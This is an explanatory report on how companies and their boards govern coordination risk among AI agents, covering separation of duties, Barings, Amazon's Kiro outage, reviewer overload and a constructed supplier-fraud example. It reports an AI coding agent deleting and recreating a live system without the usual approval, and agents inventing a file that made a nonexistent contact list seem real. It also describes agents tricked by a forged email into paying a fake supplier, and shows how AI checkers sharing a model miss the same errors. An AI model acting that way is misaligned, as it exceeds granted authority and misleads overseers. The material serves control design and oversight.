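# Board-level governance of coordination risk in enterprises deploying AI agents

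## What coordination risk is and what separation of duties prevents

Companies have begun to hand office work to AI agents, software systems that use a language model to pursue a task over many steps with little human approval. A company that runs one agent can easily end up running many, and together they can cause harm even if each stays within its own permissions. Coordination risk is the risk of such harm. Governing it at board level means that directors and senior executives, not only the engineers who build the agents, decide how much of it the company will accept, who answers for it and which warnings must reach them. Coordination among agents particularly weakens separation of duties, a control that companies designed for people and that bars any single actor from both starting and approving a consequential action.

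### Agents and systems of agents

A system is an agent if it works in a loop, rather than answering one question and stopping. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2026) describes the loop in three steps: the agent plans how to make progress on its task, acts through its software tools, and observes the outcome. It then starts again. The language model does the planning, and the software around it, called the harness, turns the model's output into actions and feeds the results back in.

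A multi-agent system consists of two or more agents that can affect what each other does or knows. The link between them may be a message, a call from one program to another, or a folder that both can read and write. Ten running copies of the same agent are ten agents, because each has its own working context. A multi-agent system can also form without anyone designing it, as when two assistants that serve different employees edit the same calendar.

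Many companies may have only undesigned coordination between their agents. Reid and colleagues at Gradient Institute, an Australian research body, talked to online marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and startups, and found that in mid-2026 companies rarely built coordination between agents on purpose. Coding tools that launch several worker agents in parallel were an exception. Agents also ran into each other in shared documents, calendars and code. The researchers had not yet seen a company deliberately connect agents across several business functions. Conversations with a selection of firms are weak evidence of how common any of this is, but they do suggest that a list of officially approved multi-agent projects would miss much of the interaction between agents.

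### Three ways for coordination to go wrong

"Coordination risk" has no settled definition. A workable one is the risk of harm that arises from how agents interact and that checking each agent alone would not reveal. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reviews several competing classifications of failures, including one that sorts them by the software layer where an engineer would fix them and another that serves as a glossary for auditors. An engineer and an auditor may therefore file the same incident under different names, so a board that asks for a count of "coordination incidents" should specify what it wants counted.

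The most familiar form is failed coordination. Reid and colleagues give the example of a contractor who asks a company chatbot for a trip to a conference in Sydney, with two nights in a hotel near the venue. The chatbot passes an accurate plain-text summary to a booking agent, but the summary contains no departure city or cabin class. The booking agent fills the gaps with defaults that suit the company's usual travelers, who are executives flying from head office. The contractor gets a business-class ticket from the wrong airport. Testing either agent alone would miss the problem, because the chatbot's summary is correct and the booking agent's defaults are sensible. The researchers propose a structured handoff, a form with fixed fields, where an empty field for the departure airport makes the booking agent stop and ask.

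Agents can also coordinate too well, passing on an error until they treat it as fact. This happened in mid-2025 in the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several AI companies share a group chat and a file system. Four of them were organising an event when one, OpenAI's o3, referred to a nonexistent contact list of 93 people. It asked another agent, Claude Sonnet, to find the list. Claude Sonnet created an empty file with a matching name, and every agent that later came across the file treated it as proof that the list was real. The four agents searched for four days, while humans repeatedly told them the list did not exist. Discussion among agents can have the same effect. In the case studies of *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), one round of peer critique eliminated a correct minority view, and one chain of agents turned weak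 evidence into a confident probability because no later stage checked the earlier stages' output.

The third form is unintended coordination, where agents jointly do something that none of them had authority to do. To show why agents will need to communicate, *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) describes an HR agent that handles new hires and an IT agent that sets up their access. Suppose the HR agent has no authority to grant access, and the IT agent may grant it only after a manager approves. The HR agent requests the same access that the new hire's predecessor had, including access to payroll records. The IT agent treats the request as already approved and grants it. The new employee can now read everyone's salary, though no manager approved this. Security engineers call an agent in the IT agent's position a confused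 deputy, because it uses its own permissions for a requester who lacks them. According to Reid and colleagues, agents built on language models are especially prone to this because developers generally do not train the models to question the authority behind an instruction.

### Why safe parts do not make a safe system

Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources commissioned the report from Gradient Institute and published it on 10 August 2026. Its central claim is that failures of a multi-agent system do not break down into failures of its parts. The argument is roughly that a test of a single agent checks whether it behaves acceptably on inputs the testers chose, but inside a system many of its inputs are other agents' outputs, which the testers never saw. Those outputs depend in turn on what the agent itself did earlier. Some of the resulting failures take several rounds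 to build up, so a test made of single questions and answers will generally miss them. Reid and colleagues conclude that a company has to assemble all the agents as it means to deploy them and run them together in a closed environment.

Assigning blame after harm occurs is also difficult. The record of who did what may be incomplete, or the decisive step may be hard to pick out even in a complete record. Better records help with both problems. In other cases there is no decisive step, because the harm grew out of many actions that were each reasonable. An investigation that looks for a faulty agent will then find none, and the company could easily be falsely reassured.

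The Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2026) is inconsistent about whether these failures are new. In its summary of the report, it says that none are entirely new and attributes the change to speed, scale and fewer chances for a human to step in, but a few paragraphs later it refers to "entirely new types of failure". Reid and colleagues themselves distinguish two kinds of problem. Some closely resemble the problems of managing people, and a company can extend its existing controls to handle them. They consider others new because replacing a person with an agent breaks an assumption that the old control relied on. This distinction is more useful than either of the Department's claims because it gives a company a reason to examine the assumptions behind its controls.

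The report also sorts deployments into three tiers, by the least amount of common governance that binds any two agents in contact:

| Tier | Who governs | Basis of trust | Who can apply controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular governance | One organisation governs every agent | The organisation knows where each agent comes from | That organisation |
| Federated governance | Several organisations share a set of rules | A shared framework or a mediating party | Each organisation for its own agents, and the shared framework |
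| Open environments | Nobody governs the whole | Verification, or no trust at all | Each organisation for its own agents, and voluntary collective action |

Most of what a board can order directly lies in the top row. A company stays in that row when an outside supplier hosts the model, because Reid and colleagues count the company and its supplier as jointly deploying one agent. But it leaves the row if it builds an agent to talk to human customers and one of them sends an agent of their own. The company is then dealing with a system it only half controls, and it may not notice.

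This framework for sorting risks draws on other people's research and on those conversations with industry. Gradient Institute did not measure how often failures occur, and the report does not prescribe particular controls. Readers who want failure rates have to go to a study the report cites.

### The one-in-three figure

Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) found that roughly one in three failures of multi-agent systems was miscoordination between agents. For their paper *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, first posted in March 2025, they collected traces, which are full records of what agents wrote and did during a task, from seven popular software frameworks for building such systems. Human experts reviewed 150 traces to draw up a list of failure types and agreed closely on how to apply it (a kappa of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement). A language model then applied the list to the full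 collection of more than 1,600 traces.

The list has 14 failure types in three groups: flaws in how people specified the system and its roles, misalignment between agents, and poor checking of the result. Misalignment includes withholding information another agent needs, not asking when a request is unclear, and acting in ways that contradict stated reasoning. It accounts for roughly one in three failures, though the exact share differs between versions of the paper. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* quotes 36.94 per cent, from an early set of some 200 traces; in the larger set, the types in that group add up to about 32 per cent.

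The figure is a share of failures and doesn't measure how often the systems failed. The models belonged to the generation of GPT-4o and Claude 3.7, which is old by now. Reid and colleagues cite the study to support their statement that communication failures are among the most common in agentic deployments, but the traces came from frameworks working through set tasks, not from a workplace such as a claims department. Dividing failures into shares is also a bit artificial, because several causes often interact. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) attaches several labels to one failure for this reason. In the early set, the largest group, at 41.77 per cent, was bad specification, much of which an engineering team could fix without involving a director. The study makes a decent case that miscoordination is a large category of failure, but a company can't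 use it to work out the size of its own exposure.

### Barings Bank and the trader who checked himself

Barings, a London merchant bank with a history of more than 230 years, did not separate duties at its futures subsidiary in Singapore. Nick Leeson joined the subsidiary in 1992 as both general manager and head trader. He had permission to exploit small price differences between the Singapore and Osaka exchanges, which carries little risk because each purchase comes with a matching sale. Instead, he placed large unauthorised bets on Japanese shares and government bonds.

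In a trading firm, the trader makes the deal and a separate back office records and settles it. The trader is the maker, who prepares an action, and the back office is the checker, who must independently approve it. A trader who wants to hide a loss must hide it from people who keep their own record of the trade. In Singapore, Leeson both traded and ran the back office, so he could make unauthorized trades, alter the number and details of the trades on record, and hide the losses in secret accounts.

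The Board of Banking Supervision, which investigated for the British government, published its *Report into the collapse of Barings Bank* (1995) on 18 July 1995. Kenneth Clarke, the finance minister, told Parliament that day that the hidden loss was more than £20 million at the end of 1993, more than £200 million at the end of 1994, and £827 million when the bank collapsed on 26 February 1995 (Hansard, 1995). The Reserve Bank of Australia's *Implications of the Barings Collapse for Bank Supervisors* (1995), a summary of the inquiry, puts the total at £927 million, including the cost of closing out the positions.

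In 1994, Barings' internal auditors recommended that Leeson, as a trader, should not be responsible for the back office. They wrote, "There is a significant risk that controls could be overridden by the general manager" (Los Angeles Times, 1995). Their report went to senior management in London, but the bank kept Leeson in both roles because of his experience and the profits he seemed to bring in, according to *Collapse of Barings* by Singapore's National Library Board.

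Acting within a few months on the audit's recommendation to split one man's job might have saved Barings. The audit took place in the summer of 1994, and about three quarters of the £827 million loss built up after the end of that year. The loss at year end, roughly £200 million, was less than the group's recorded capital of around £350 million. The Reserve Bank of Australia thought the bank might have survived if the loss had been discovered in December.

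Other checks also failed. London sent Singapore the money to fund the losses without any independent check on the requests. Barings booked more than £300 million of it as loans to clients who had put up only about £31 million in collateral, and its management didn't ask why. The external auditor in Singapore judged the controls there satisfactory. Separation of duties cannot by itself ensure that the people responsible for checking do so.

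### Who does what in a company

Clarke told Parliament that nobody at Barings had accepted responsibility for Leeson's activities throughout 1994. Leeson nominally reported through several lines of management at once. The inquiry's lessons for managers therefore include a clear division of labour, which can also be applied to AI agents.

Engineering teams build the agents, set their permissions and watch them run. Executives decide which business processes agents may carry out and own the resulting risk; they can redesign or stop a process, which engineers often can't. The board sets the risk appetite, meaning the amount and kind of risk the company may take, and holds the executives to it. Internal audit tests the controls and reports to the board independently of the managers who run them. The audit committee, a small group of directors, receives those reports and follows up until management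 has fixed what the auditors found. At Barings, the auditors found the problem, but the process failed after escalation, which means passing a decision or information to a level with more authority under a rule set beforehand. The report reached people who had the authority to act, and they left things as they were.

### What the control takes for granted

Separation of duties depends on three assumptions about the actors it separates. These assumptions hold often enough for human employees that a company seldom has to think about them.

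Separation of duties assumes, first, that the two actors are distinct. At Barings, the breach of this assumption was visible on the organisation chart. With agents, it can be harder to spot. An agent may act through an account that several people share, or with permissions inherited from the engineer who started it, as in an outage at Amazon. Several agents' narrow permissions may combine into a power that the company would not give any single employee. An agent that can launch other agents may set one up to take a step it has no permission to take itself, and the log will then show two names even though one agent created the other. Reid and colleagues think existing standards can solve the identity part of this problem by giving every running copy its own lasting identity, tied to a named person who answers for it.

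Separation of duties also depends on independent judgement. Suppose each of two checkers misses one bad payment in ten. If their misses are independent, one bad payment in a hundred gets past both. If they always miss the same ones, one in ten still gets through, and the second checker adds expense but no protection. Agents built on the same model tend to make correlated errors, a problem that appeared when Anthropic had one AI agent supervise another in a shop. Reid and colleagues cite a comparison of more than 350 language models in which two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time. A human checker would restore some independence, but agents can produce requests faster than people can read them, and a tired reviewer who approves by reflex provides little independent judgement.

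The last assumption is that collusion is risky for the people involved. If Barings had run a separate back office in Singapore, Leeson would have needed an accomplice there who was willing to risk dismissal and prosecution. Those risks do not deter an agent. An agent can be tricked into misusing its authority (the confused deputy problem), so no one has to bribe it. Agents can also start acting in concert by adapting to each other's actions, without sending a message that anyone could intercept. The department's example is two sellers' agents that match each other's price rises, but that involves two companies, and evidence from inside a single company would be more relevant here. In some ways, agents are easier to monitor and test than staff. A company can log every exchange between them and deliberately introduce faults into their handoffs to see which go undetected, on a scale that staff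 would not tolerate.

Reid and colleagues place separation of duties among the controls that a company can extend to agents without reinventing them. But they also list what is new about agents, including short-lived identities, one flaw copied across a whole population, and deterrents that have no effect. Each of these undercuts one of the three assumptions. Both points can be true if extending the rule means more than telling one agent to request and another to approve. The company also has to build in, and keep testing, the independence between maker and checker that two employees would already have had.

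## Amazon's Kiro outage: an agent with an engineer's permissions

In December 2025, a coding agent at Amazon called Kiro reportedly set out to delete and rebuild a live system without the second person's approval that such a change would normally have needed. Kiro is a product of Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud-computing arm, whose engineers also use it. As far as anyone has reported, the outage involved only one agent, so it isn't strictly a case of coordination risk. But the underlying weakness, that the agent works with its user's permissions, applies to every other agent the same engineer starts.

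### Thirteen hours without Cost Explorer

The Financial Times reported the outage on 19 February 2026, citing four people familiar with the matter. According to The Decoder's summary, *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, engineers let Kiro make certain changes in mid-December. No published account gives the exact task. A senior AWS employee told the newspaper only that engineers had let the agent "resolve an issue without intervention". Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", meaning the servers, settings and software that a service runs on. Rebuilding from scratch is a common way to clear a fault in a test system, but it is drastic in a system that customers are using. The interruption reportedly lasted 13 hours.

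The outage did little damage. It interrupted AWS Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their cloud spending, in one of AWS's two regions in mainland China. In its reply, Amazon called the event brief and "extremely limited" and said no customer had inquired about it. A spokesperson confirmed the interruption to Reuters, but TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* notes that Amazon neither confirmed nor denied the deletion. The claims about the deletion and the 13-hour duration therefore rest on the Financial Times and its sources.

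The newspaper also reported that AWS normally required a second person to approve changes of this kind, but that the engineers involved did not need that approval. This is the most important detail for separation of duties, and nobody has explained publicly why the requirement didn't apply to them.

### How two actors become one

Cloud companies control access largely through roles, which are named sets of permissions. According to the Financial Times, AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the person operating them and gave them the same permissions. In a setup like that, events run roughly as follows:

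1. An engineer takes on a role that permits many actions, including deleting an environment, and receives a temporary digital key for it.
2. The engineer starts the agent, which works with the same key.
3. The agent plans a repair and sends a command to delete the environment.
4. The access system checks whether the role permits deletion. It does, so the command runs.
5. The log records an action by the engineer's role.

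The engineer and the agent share one identity in the access system, so the system cannot determine which of them chose to delete the environment or require one to approve what the other proposed.

Broad roles are tolerable for people partly because people leave most of their permissions unused. An engineer fixing a spending dashboard may well be able to delete it, but would probably hesitate, ask a colleague or wait for a quiet hour. Companies never had to write that restraint into the role. An agent given the same role gets the same permissions, but whether it shows similar restraint depends on the model and its instructions.

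By default, Kiro requests authorization before taking any action, and users configure which actions it may take, an AWS spokesperson told The Stack. With the prompt on, the agent is the maker and the engineer is a separate checker. But the prompt is part of the agent's own software, the harness, where Reid and colleagues also locate such approvals, and the user can loosen it. The phrase "without intervention" suggests that the engineers had loosened it or were approving by reflex, though no published account confirms either. Even when the prompt works, the engineer who wanted the repair can approve it without a colleague's review.

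It is safer to give the agent its own identity and a role that does not permit deletion. The command in step 4 then fails and becomes a request, which the access system can route to someone other than the engineer who started the agent. This works well for one agent, but a company with several also has to watch what their narrow roles permit in combination, as the supplier payment in the next section shows.

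### User error or AI error

Amazon attributed the outage to "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said the engineer had used a role with "broader permissions than expected", that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand, and that the involvement of AI tools was a coincidence. This explanation is fair as an account of the access system, which would have let a person delete the environment too. Amazon also said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but it published no figures. Outsiders would most want to know how often such mistakes happen, because an overly broad role does more harm if agents use its rarely used permissions more readily than people do.

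The two sides also disagree about how many outages there were. Several Amazon employees told the Financial Times about a second one, involving another Amazon coding assistant, Amazon Q Developer. The senior AWS employee called both outages "small but entirely foreseeable". Amazon first told the newspaper that the second incident had not affected a "customer facing AWS service", then said on its website that the claim that a second event had affected AWS was "entirely false". The two replies are compatible if the second incident affected something outside AWS, but they read oddly together. AWS also told The Decoder about safeguards added "following these events", though the plural could easily be loose drafting.

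The dispute makes little difference to the fix, because both accounts call for a narrower role and a second person. Amazon says it has since made peer review mandatory for access to live (production) systems. The Decoder argues that adding these safeguards only afterwards fits poorly with the claim of user error. This objection is weak, since a sensible company would also add peer review after a purely human mistake.

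The Stack noted that Amazon did not specify who counts as a peer under the new rule, or whether the rule applies to an agent's access. Approving access is also different from approving an action. If a colleague approves an engineer's access for the afternoon and the engineer then starts an agent, the agent can send a delete command that the colleague never sees.

Whether an event is labelled an AI incident matters much more once somebody has to report it upward. According to Amazon, AWS had no AI incidents, while the newspaper counted two. The OECD's *Amazon AWS Outages Linked to Autonomous AI Coding Tool* (2026), a machine-written entry in the organisation's incident monitor, treats the 13-hour outage as an AI incident. Because the label is disputed, a director who asked for a list of AI incidents might never hear of this outage, even if no manager lied. A reporting threshold avoids the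 dispute if it is based on what happened, such as an unapproved change taking down a live service.

### The retail outages of March 2026

On 5 March 2026, three months after the Cost Explorer outage, Amazon's shopping site and app failed for nearly six hours. Customers could not check out, see prices or open their accounts. It was one of four high-severity incidents that week. Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president responsible for the online shop's infrastructure, wrote to staff that the availability of the site "has not been good recently" and put the outages on the agenda of a weekly operations meeting. Attendance is normally optional, but Techzine, citing the Financial Times, reports that he made it compulsory. Amazon describes the meeting as routine.

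A briefing note for the meeting described a "trend of incidents" with a "high blast radius", meaning that the damage spread widely. It listed changes made with the help of generative AI among the contributing factors and acknowledged that the company had not fully established safeguards for such uses. Somebody removed the reference to AI before the meeting. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the Financial Times saw both versions, and Fortune (2026) reports that CNBC also viewed the document and reported the deletion. The reason for the deletion isn't public. The author may have found the claim to be wrong, or somebody may have found it embarrassing. If the claim was right, the people at the meeting received a warning that omitted one suspected cause.

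The Financial Times also reported a new rule requiring junior and mid-level engineers to get a senior engineer's sign-off for all AI-assisted changes. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* presents the rule as fact. Amazon denied it in *‘Proceed with caution’* (Rogelberg, 2026) and in a public statement. Amazon said in the statement that only one of the incidents involved AI tools, and that in that case an engineer had followed bad advice that a tool drew from an outdated internal wiki. It added that none of the incidents involved AI-written code and that the Financial Times had corrected some of its initial assertions.

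Business Insider, again citing internal documents, reported a 90-day "code safety reset". According to NDTV's summary, the plan covered roughly 335 systems that directly affect customers. Engineers had to get two people to review each change, record it in an approval tool and pass automated reliability checks. Treadwell called this "controlled friction". The reset applied to critical changes whether or not engineers had used AI to write them, so Amazon could have imposed it and still be right to deny a rule aimed specifically at AI. Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* prints the plan beside Amazon's denials, and Amazon does not dispute the reset in any of the denials quoted there.

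The same documents give causes for two of the outages. On 2 March, customers saw wrong delivery times at checkout, and Amazon lost about 120,000 orders. Amazon's assistant Q was part of the cause. On 5 March, Amazon lost 6.3 million orders after somebody deployed a change without going through the formal documentation and approval process. The reports do not attribute that change to AI. If the documents are right, a sign-off rule for AI-assisted changes would have applied to the change behind the week's largest loss of orders only if AI had helped to write the code.

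Treadwell's message, the briefing note, its editing, the reset and the numbers of lost orders all come from leaked internal documents that reporters saw. Amazon has confirmed the meeting, the review of recent outages and one incident involving an AI tool. Neither Amazon's statements nor the press coverage mentions its board or any board committee, and Treadwell is the most senior person the reports connect with the response. The board may have discussed the outages in private, but there is no public record that it did.

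### What happens to the reviewers

Senior sign-off is the obvious remedy when changes lack a second person who did not start them and can refuse them, whether or not Amazon adopted it. But it relies on a small group of experienced people, just as agents are giving them more to read. Amazon cut 16,000 corporate jobs in January 2026, and several engineers told the Financial Times that they were dealing with more urgent incidents as a result. Amazon disputes that the cuts caused more disruption.

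A study of another company offers good evidence of how a large increase in AI-assisted work affects reviewers. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a mid-sized software firm whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that engineers should use AI to double their output within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, which normally waits for a reviewer before it is merged into the shared version. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Among the 564 developers who were active in at least three months, output per active developer reached 2.09 times its early-2025 level.

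| Measure | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share with at least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| Share that a human approved without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Share with an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |
| Share merged | 91% | 85% |

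The number of pull requests grew by a factor of 3.1 while the number of reviewers grew by a factor of 1.5, so He and colleagues estimate that the load per reviewer about doubled. That estimate includes pull requests that no human reviewed. Based on the shares in the table, the number each reviewer handled probably rose by a factor closer to 1.6. Most of the extra work went into approvals without comment. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, while silent approvals roughly doubled. Pull requests that got a substantive human review moved more slowly than before the surge, and the company kept up by letting much of the rest skip human review.

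The study found no visible collapse in quality. The merge rate fell from 91 to 85 per cent, which the researchers call essentially flat, although the unmerged share rose from 9 to 15 per cent. The share of pull requests that undo an earlier change (reverts) fell slightly. Both measures are crude, as He and colleagues admit. A high merge rate means little if reviewers have become more lenient, growing volume dilutes the share of reverts, and neither figure captures defects or outages. The study can rule out a sudden surge in reverts, but not the occasional disaster that a second approver is mainly there to prevent.

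The study has other limits. Developers chose when to start using AI, and the 2.09 figure includes trends that affected everyone at the company. The researchers' main estimate of the gain from AI is 1.46 times. They studied one enthusiastic firm with no cap on spending for AI tools, and consider their results closer to an upper bound than to an average. The uncertainty about causes matters less for the reviewers, who had to deal with the extra pull requests whatever had produced them. A more serious gap is that nobody knows how carefully they read the changes they approved without comment, since the record looks the same whether an experienced engineer studied a change and had nothing to add or clicked without reading.

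### Limits on load and planted errors

Suppose ten senior engineers can each spare five hours a week for reviews, and a careful review takes twenty minutes. Together they can review 150 changes a week. If agents raise the volume to 300, the engineers must shorten each review to ten minutes, delay half the changes, or let half through unread. Without a rule, they make this choice one change at a time, while impatient colleagues wait. If the company limits the load to 150 reviews a week, any further changes wait or take another route agreed beforehand.

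He and colleagues similarly recommend setting targets for the coverage and depth of review alongside targets for output, deciding in advance which changes may skip human review, and keeping track of the code that humans no longer check. A sensible policy would decide which changes need human review by the damage they could do. Automated tests can be enough for a correction to a help page, but a person should always approve the deletion of a live environment.

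At the company in the study, limiting each reviewer to the old load would have covered only about half of the pull requests by April 2026. The company would then have had to hire more reviewers, accept slower output or let some pull requests merge without human review. An engineering team can't properly make that decision alone when an executive sets its output target, so that executive should make it.

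Some firms instead drop human review. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) quotes an instruction that the software company StrongDM gives its agents, that humans must not review code. This policy at least doesn't treat tired reviewers as a safeguard, but it leaves tests and automated reviewers as the only checks, and they may miss the same errors as the agent that wrote the code.

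The twenty minutes in the example are a guess, so a company needs to test how much work its reviewers can handle. It can do this by planting errors. A team independent of the reviewers prepares changes with known faults, such as a permission that is far too broad or a command that would erase customer data, and adds them to the normal queue at a low rate. A technical block keeps these changes out of the live system even if a reviewer approves them. The share that reviewers catch directly measures how well the review works. Airports test baggage screeners in much the same way, with software that inserts images of fake weapons into X-ray scans.

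Planted errors would help distinguish a quick, competent approval from a reflex, which the silent approvals in the study by He and colleagues cannot do. A company can also compare the catch rate on quiet and busy days and set the limit on reviewers' load below the point where the rate drops. This takes a fair number of tests. If reviewers catch 18 of 20 planted errors, the measured rate is 90 per cent, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 68 to 99 per cent. With 90 caught out of 100, the range narrows to roughly 82 to 95 per cent. Teams will usually have to pool results over months, and an individual reviewer's score will mostly be noise.

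However, the method takes up reviewing time, which is already scarce, and it covers only the kinds of fault that somebody thought to plant. Reviewers should know that tests take place, but not when. If managers punish individual misses, reviewers will learn to reject anything unfamiliar, and the queue will grow. The company can also give the same planted changes to the automated reviewers and compare the misses to see how often a fault gets past both.

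## A supplier payment handled by several agents: permissions that add up

Even if a company gives each agent its own narrow role, one dishonest email can lead the agents to pay a supplier that does not exist. At Amazon, by contrast, Kiro worked with an engineer's broad permissions. Finance departments already use generative AI to process invoices and prepare accounting entries, according to *Internal Controls Over Generative AI* (2026), a guide from the consultancy Uniqus. Separation of duties matters a great deal in this work because anyone who can both invent a supplier and pay it can steal.

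### Three agents and one false request

The following example is constructed. A company uses three agents to pay its suppliers:

- The records agent reads a shared mailbox, adds new suppliers to the supplier file and updates their bank details.
- The matching agent reads invoices from the same mailbox, checks that the supplier is on file, and approves the invoice by adding it to a payment list. Above $5,000 it also looks for a purchase order, the company's own record of what it ordered.
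- The payment agent pays everything on the list into the bank account shown in the supplier file.

Each agent has its own account. The IT department checks every quarter for accounts that combine two conflicting duties and finds none.

A fraudster then emails the mailbox, posing as a new maintenance contractor, and attaches a registration form and an invoice for $4,800. The records agent finds the form complete and adds the contractor to the supplier file. The matching agent finds the supplier on file and the amount below $5,000, so it approves the invoice. The payment agent compares the bank account on the invoice with the one in the supplier file. The two match because the fraudster supplied both, so the agent sends the money.

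| Duties that must stay apart | What one actor could do with both | Does any agent hold both? | Can one email set off both? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing supplier records and approving invoices | Invent a supplier and approve its bill | No | Yes |
| Changing supplier records and releasing payments | Divert a genuine payment to another account | No | Yes |
| Approving invoices and releasing payments | Pay a bill for work nobody did | No | Yes |

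The quarterly review checks only whether any agent holds both duties, so it misses the fraud, which depends on what one email can trigger.

Human clerks fall for such emails too, but a clerk might wonder why she had never heard of this contractor and call the maintenance department. The company probably never wrote that call into its procedure. It has to do so once agents take over, because none of the three agents is instructed to check whether anyone ordered the work.

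### A test for paths between conflicting duties

A company can search for such routes before a fraudster finds one. Software for checking access usually looks at one account at a time, whereas this test follows a request from one account to the next:

1. Draw a node for every agent, every person, and every record that several of them use, such as a mailbox or a database. Add a node for outsiders who can send something in.
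2. Draw an arrow from one node to another wherever a request or data can pass, even if nobody intends it to.
3. Label each node with the duties it can carry out.
4. List the pairs of duties that must stay apart.
5. Mark the independent approvers. An approver counts only if it can block the action, checks at least one fact that the requester did not supply, and is outside the requester's control.
6. Choose a node that can start a request and follow the arrows from it, stopping at each independent approver. If the requester is also an approver, do not stop there, because nobody is independent of themselves.
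7. Flag the requester if the nodes reached carry both duties of a listed pair. Repeat for every node that can start a request.

Let *D(v)* be the set of duties at node *v*, and let *R(r)* be the set of nodes that a requester *r* can reach, including *r* itself, after deleting every approver other than *r*. The requester fails the check if the union of *D(v)* over all *v* in *R(r)* contains both members of a forbidden pair. The check takes one search of the map per requester, which an ordinary laptop can do in seconds for several hundred nodes.

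The hard part is deciding who counts as an independent approver. For a small invoice, the matching agent consults only a supplier record that came from the same email, so it fails the condition about facts, even though the IT department might well list it as a checker. An approving agent that shares a model with the agents it checks may not be independent either, as Anthropic found when one agent supervised another in a shop.

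### Running the test before and after a fix

The original design has seven nodes: the outsider, the mailbox, the supplier file, the payment list and the three agents. Starting from the outsider, the search reaches the mailbox, then the records and matching agents, then the supplier file and the payment list, and finally the payment agent. It passes through no approver and collects all three duties, so the test flags all three pairs. A search starting from an employee gives the same result, because employees can also write to the mailbox.

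Checking new suppliers stops the false contractor. With this check, the records agent writes to a holding file, and a purchasing officer decides which entries go into the live supplier file. She first checks with the department that supposedly hired the supplier, and phones the supplier on a number she has looked up herself. But an outsider's email can still lead to both an approved invoice and a payment, so a real supplier could bill for work it never did and be paid.

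To close that gap, the company has the matching agent send each invoice to the manager whose budget pays for the work, and only that manager can put it on the payment list. An outsider can no longer set off any of the three duties without an approver, but the approvers now fail the test. The purchasing officer could email in a change to a genuine supplier's bank details, accept it herself, and collect the money when a manager innocently confirms the next invoice. A manager could send in a false bill from a friendly supplier and confirm it.

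A treasurer who must release each payment closes both gaps, provided she does her own checks. She could phone suppliers whose bank details have recently changed and ask for proof of the work behind unusual bills. The table shows how many of the three pairs the test flags as the company adds each approver.

| Who starts the request | Original design | Officer checks suppliers | Managers also confirm invoices | Treasurer also releases payments |
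|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Purchasing officer | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Budget manager | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Treasurer | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The agents also pass in the final design, which covers the case where the records agent invents a supplier by mistake.

The final design has a different person in charge of each duty, much as the company would have had before it bought any agents. The agents still save a lot of reading, typing and comparing. But if the company pays 2,000 small invoices a month and each confirmation takes two minutes, its managers spend about 67 hours a month on confirmations. Depending on its risk appetite, the company could reasonably drop the treasurer's check, accept some risk from a dishonest insider, and have internal audit phone a sample of suppliers instead.

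The test can find a route but doesn't measure how likely anyone is to use it. In a company whose agents all share email and calendars, it may flag almost everyone until somebody removes some of the connections. It also assumes that approvers catch every problem, but tired approvers miss things, so planted errors are still necessary.

A missing arrow is worse than any of these, because an incomplete map can pass the test. Reid and colleagues recommend recording how information actually flows between agents and showing it as a graph to the people who oversee them. A company can compare that graph with its own map. If a connection appears in the records but not on the map, the company should find out why, add the connection and run the test again. It should also repeat the test whenever an agent gets a new tool.

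### The confused deputy and how to control delegation

The payment agent is a confused deputy, like the IT agent that gave a new employee access to payroll records. Norm Hardy described the problem in a 1988 paper, *The Confused Deputy*. In his case, a compiler, a program that translates code into a form a computer can run, had permission to write to a protected directory. It kept usage statistics there, and the directory also held the company's billing records. A user asked the compiler to save some output to the billing file. The user didn't have permission to write there, but the compiler did, so it overwrote the billing records.

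Hardy's compiler had two sources of authority, its own and the user's, and could not keep track of which one it was using. An agent has a worse version of this problem, because requests, facts and claims of approval all reach it as text. Reid and colleagues therefore propose that no agent treat another's output as proof of authorisation. They recommend several controls along a delegation chain, the sequence of people and agents through which a task and its permissions pass.

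One safeguard is to narrow permissions at each handover. A company could attach a digital permit to each task, listing what the original requester may ask for. An agent may pass on the same list or a shorter one, and only an approver may add to it. An action goes ahead only if both the permit and the agent's own role allow it. An outsider's permit might cover proposing a supplier and submitting an invoice, while the matching agent's role is to approve invoices. The two lists have nothing in common, so the agent can't approve the false contractor's invoice. Ordinary software should compare the lists, because a cleverly worded email might sway a language model.

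Reid and colleagues also want fresh authorisation at every privileged step, especially after a handover, a delay or a retry. Suppose the purchasing officer approves a supplier on Monday and withdraws the approval on Wednesday after a complaint. If the payment agent relies on Monday's approval, it will still pay the supplier on Friday. In a long chain of agents, a withdrawal also has to interrupt those already at work.

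Reid and colleagues advise recording each agent's identity and named owner in the system that already manages employees' access. An agent that serves many people must also record whom it is serving in each task. Otherwise the company can tell which agent approved an invoice but not who requested the approval. In the example, all three agents could work properly and have diligent owners while nobody was responsible for the payment as it passed between them, so somebody, probably the finance director, has to own the whole process.

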